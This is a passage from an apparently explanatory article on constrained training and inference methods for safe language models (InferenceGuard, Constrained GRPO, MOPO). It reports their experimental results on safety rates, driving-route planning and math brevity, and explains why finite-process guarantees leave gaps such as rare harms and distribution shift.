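The practical algorithm, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches its possible responses. It samples several continuations, estimates whether each can finish within the budget, keeps the best and repeats. A small neural network makes these estimates when safety scores are available only for complete responses. If no sampled continuation is safe, the algorithm excludes the tokens that failed at each position and samples again.

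Ji and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 3,400 test prompts in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and counted a response as safe if its total cost was at most 10. The safety rate was 91.04 percent for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety. Several alternatives that added a weighted safety cost to the task cost had reasonable average costs, but they still produced responses over the limit and were too cautious on prompts that already led to safe answers.

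The theorem covers an exact optimal policy, so the 9 percent of Alpaca responses over the limit do not contradict it. The algorithm can run out of samples before it finds a safe response, and its estimates can be wrong. Ji and colleagues leave open whether the guarantee extends to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

### Training a model to meet several limits

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies indicator costs to the training of language models and vision-language models. It extends GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each response's reward is from the group's average. The paper adds constraints by giving each indicator cost a Lagrange multiplier.

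The order in which an algorithm combines and normalizes signals affects their weights. If it first combines the reward and costs and then divides by the standard deviation of the combined score, σ_total, a signal with multiplier λ and standard deviation σ has an effective weight of λσ/σ_total. A violation that occurs in one of 16 responses has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so it has about a quarter of the weight of a signal with the same multiplier and a standard deviation of 1. Changing one multiplier also changes σ_total and therefore the effective weights of all the other signals.

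Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each signal separately before combining them, so that each multiplier has its intended weight. They acknowledge that this changes the original objective. The multiplier therefore no longer exactly equals the increase in optimal reward from an extra unit of budget.

One experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with lava and a limited battery, and allowed each kind of violation at a rate of 1 percent. Over five random seeds, standardising before combining made training more stable and let the violation rates rise towards the limits. Combining before standardising kept the rates near zero, which was more cautious than the designer had asked for.

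They then trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving routes, with a target of at least 99 percent for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying within drivable areas and driving in the correct direction. The table gives results for the first stage of a difficult set of test scenes. PPO-Lagrangian is an older constrained method that also trains a network to estimate future rewards.

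| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, one reward that is zero after any violation | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| Constrained, combining first | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.743 |
| Constrained, standardising first | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.737 |

Separate constraints worked better than a single reward that fell to zero after any violation. With that reward, a model gets the same score for one violation as for several, so it has little guidance on how to improve. But none of the methods reached 99 percent on both measures in the table. The constraints acted as targets during training, and the trained models could still violate them.

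For a set of school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues made brevity the reward and correctness a constraint. This prevented the model from sacrificing accuracy to shorten its answers. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7 percent of problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. With GDPO, a method that combines several rewards without constraints, it used 127 tokens but answered 76.8 percent correctly. With PPO-Lagrangian, it was slightly more accurate, at 89.1 percent, but used 328 tokens.

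Rare harms remain difficult for this kind of training. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and each group contains 16 responses, about 98 percent of groups contain no harmful response. All responses in such a group have the same safety cost, so comparing them doesn't teach the model which to avoid.

In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) also trains language models on one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. His algorithm, MOPO, learns from human preferences and works with models of several billion parameters.

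### What the finite theorems leave open for language models

With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, a language model can produce only finitely many texts, so the theorems for finite processes apply in principle. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and no computer can run backward elimination or solve a linear program over that many states. The methods above use sampling and neural networks, and the theorems do not guarantee that these methods find an optimal or even a feasible policy.

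A language model also normally gives every token a positive probability. Training can make a prohibited response extremely unlikely, but its probability is zero only if the system removes it during generation. Even then, the guarantee covers only responses that the safety model scores as harmful, so a dangerous response with a low score can still be generated, as with the overlooked detour. The text may also omit a fact needed to judge the harm, such as whether someone asking about a toxic chemical wants to store it safely or poison someone.

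Whether a policy meets a limit on its average violation rate depends on the mix of prompts or situations in training. The policy can violate the constraint often on one kind of prompt if it rarely does so on the others, and it may exceed the limit when the mix changes. In the driving test, a second stage placed the models in synthetic scenes that required corrective manoeuvres. For the constrained model that standardised first, the share of scenes without an at-fault collision fell from 95.7 to 85.3 percent, and the share on drivable areas fell from 92.8 to 83.0 percent.
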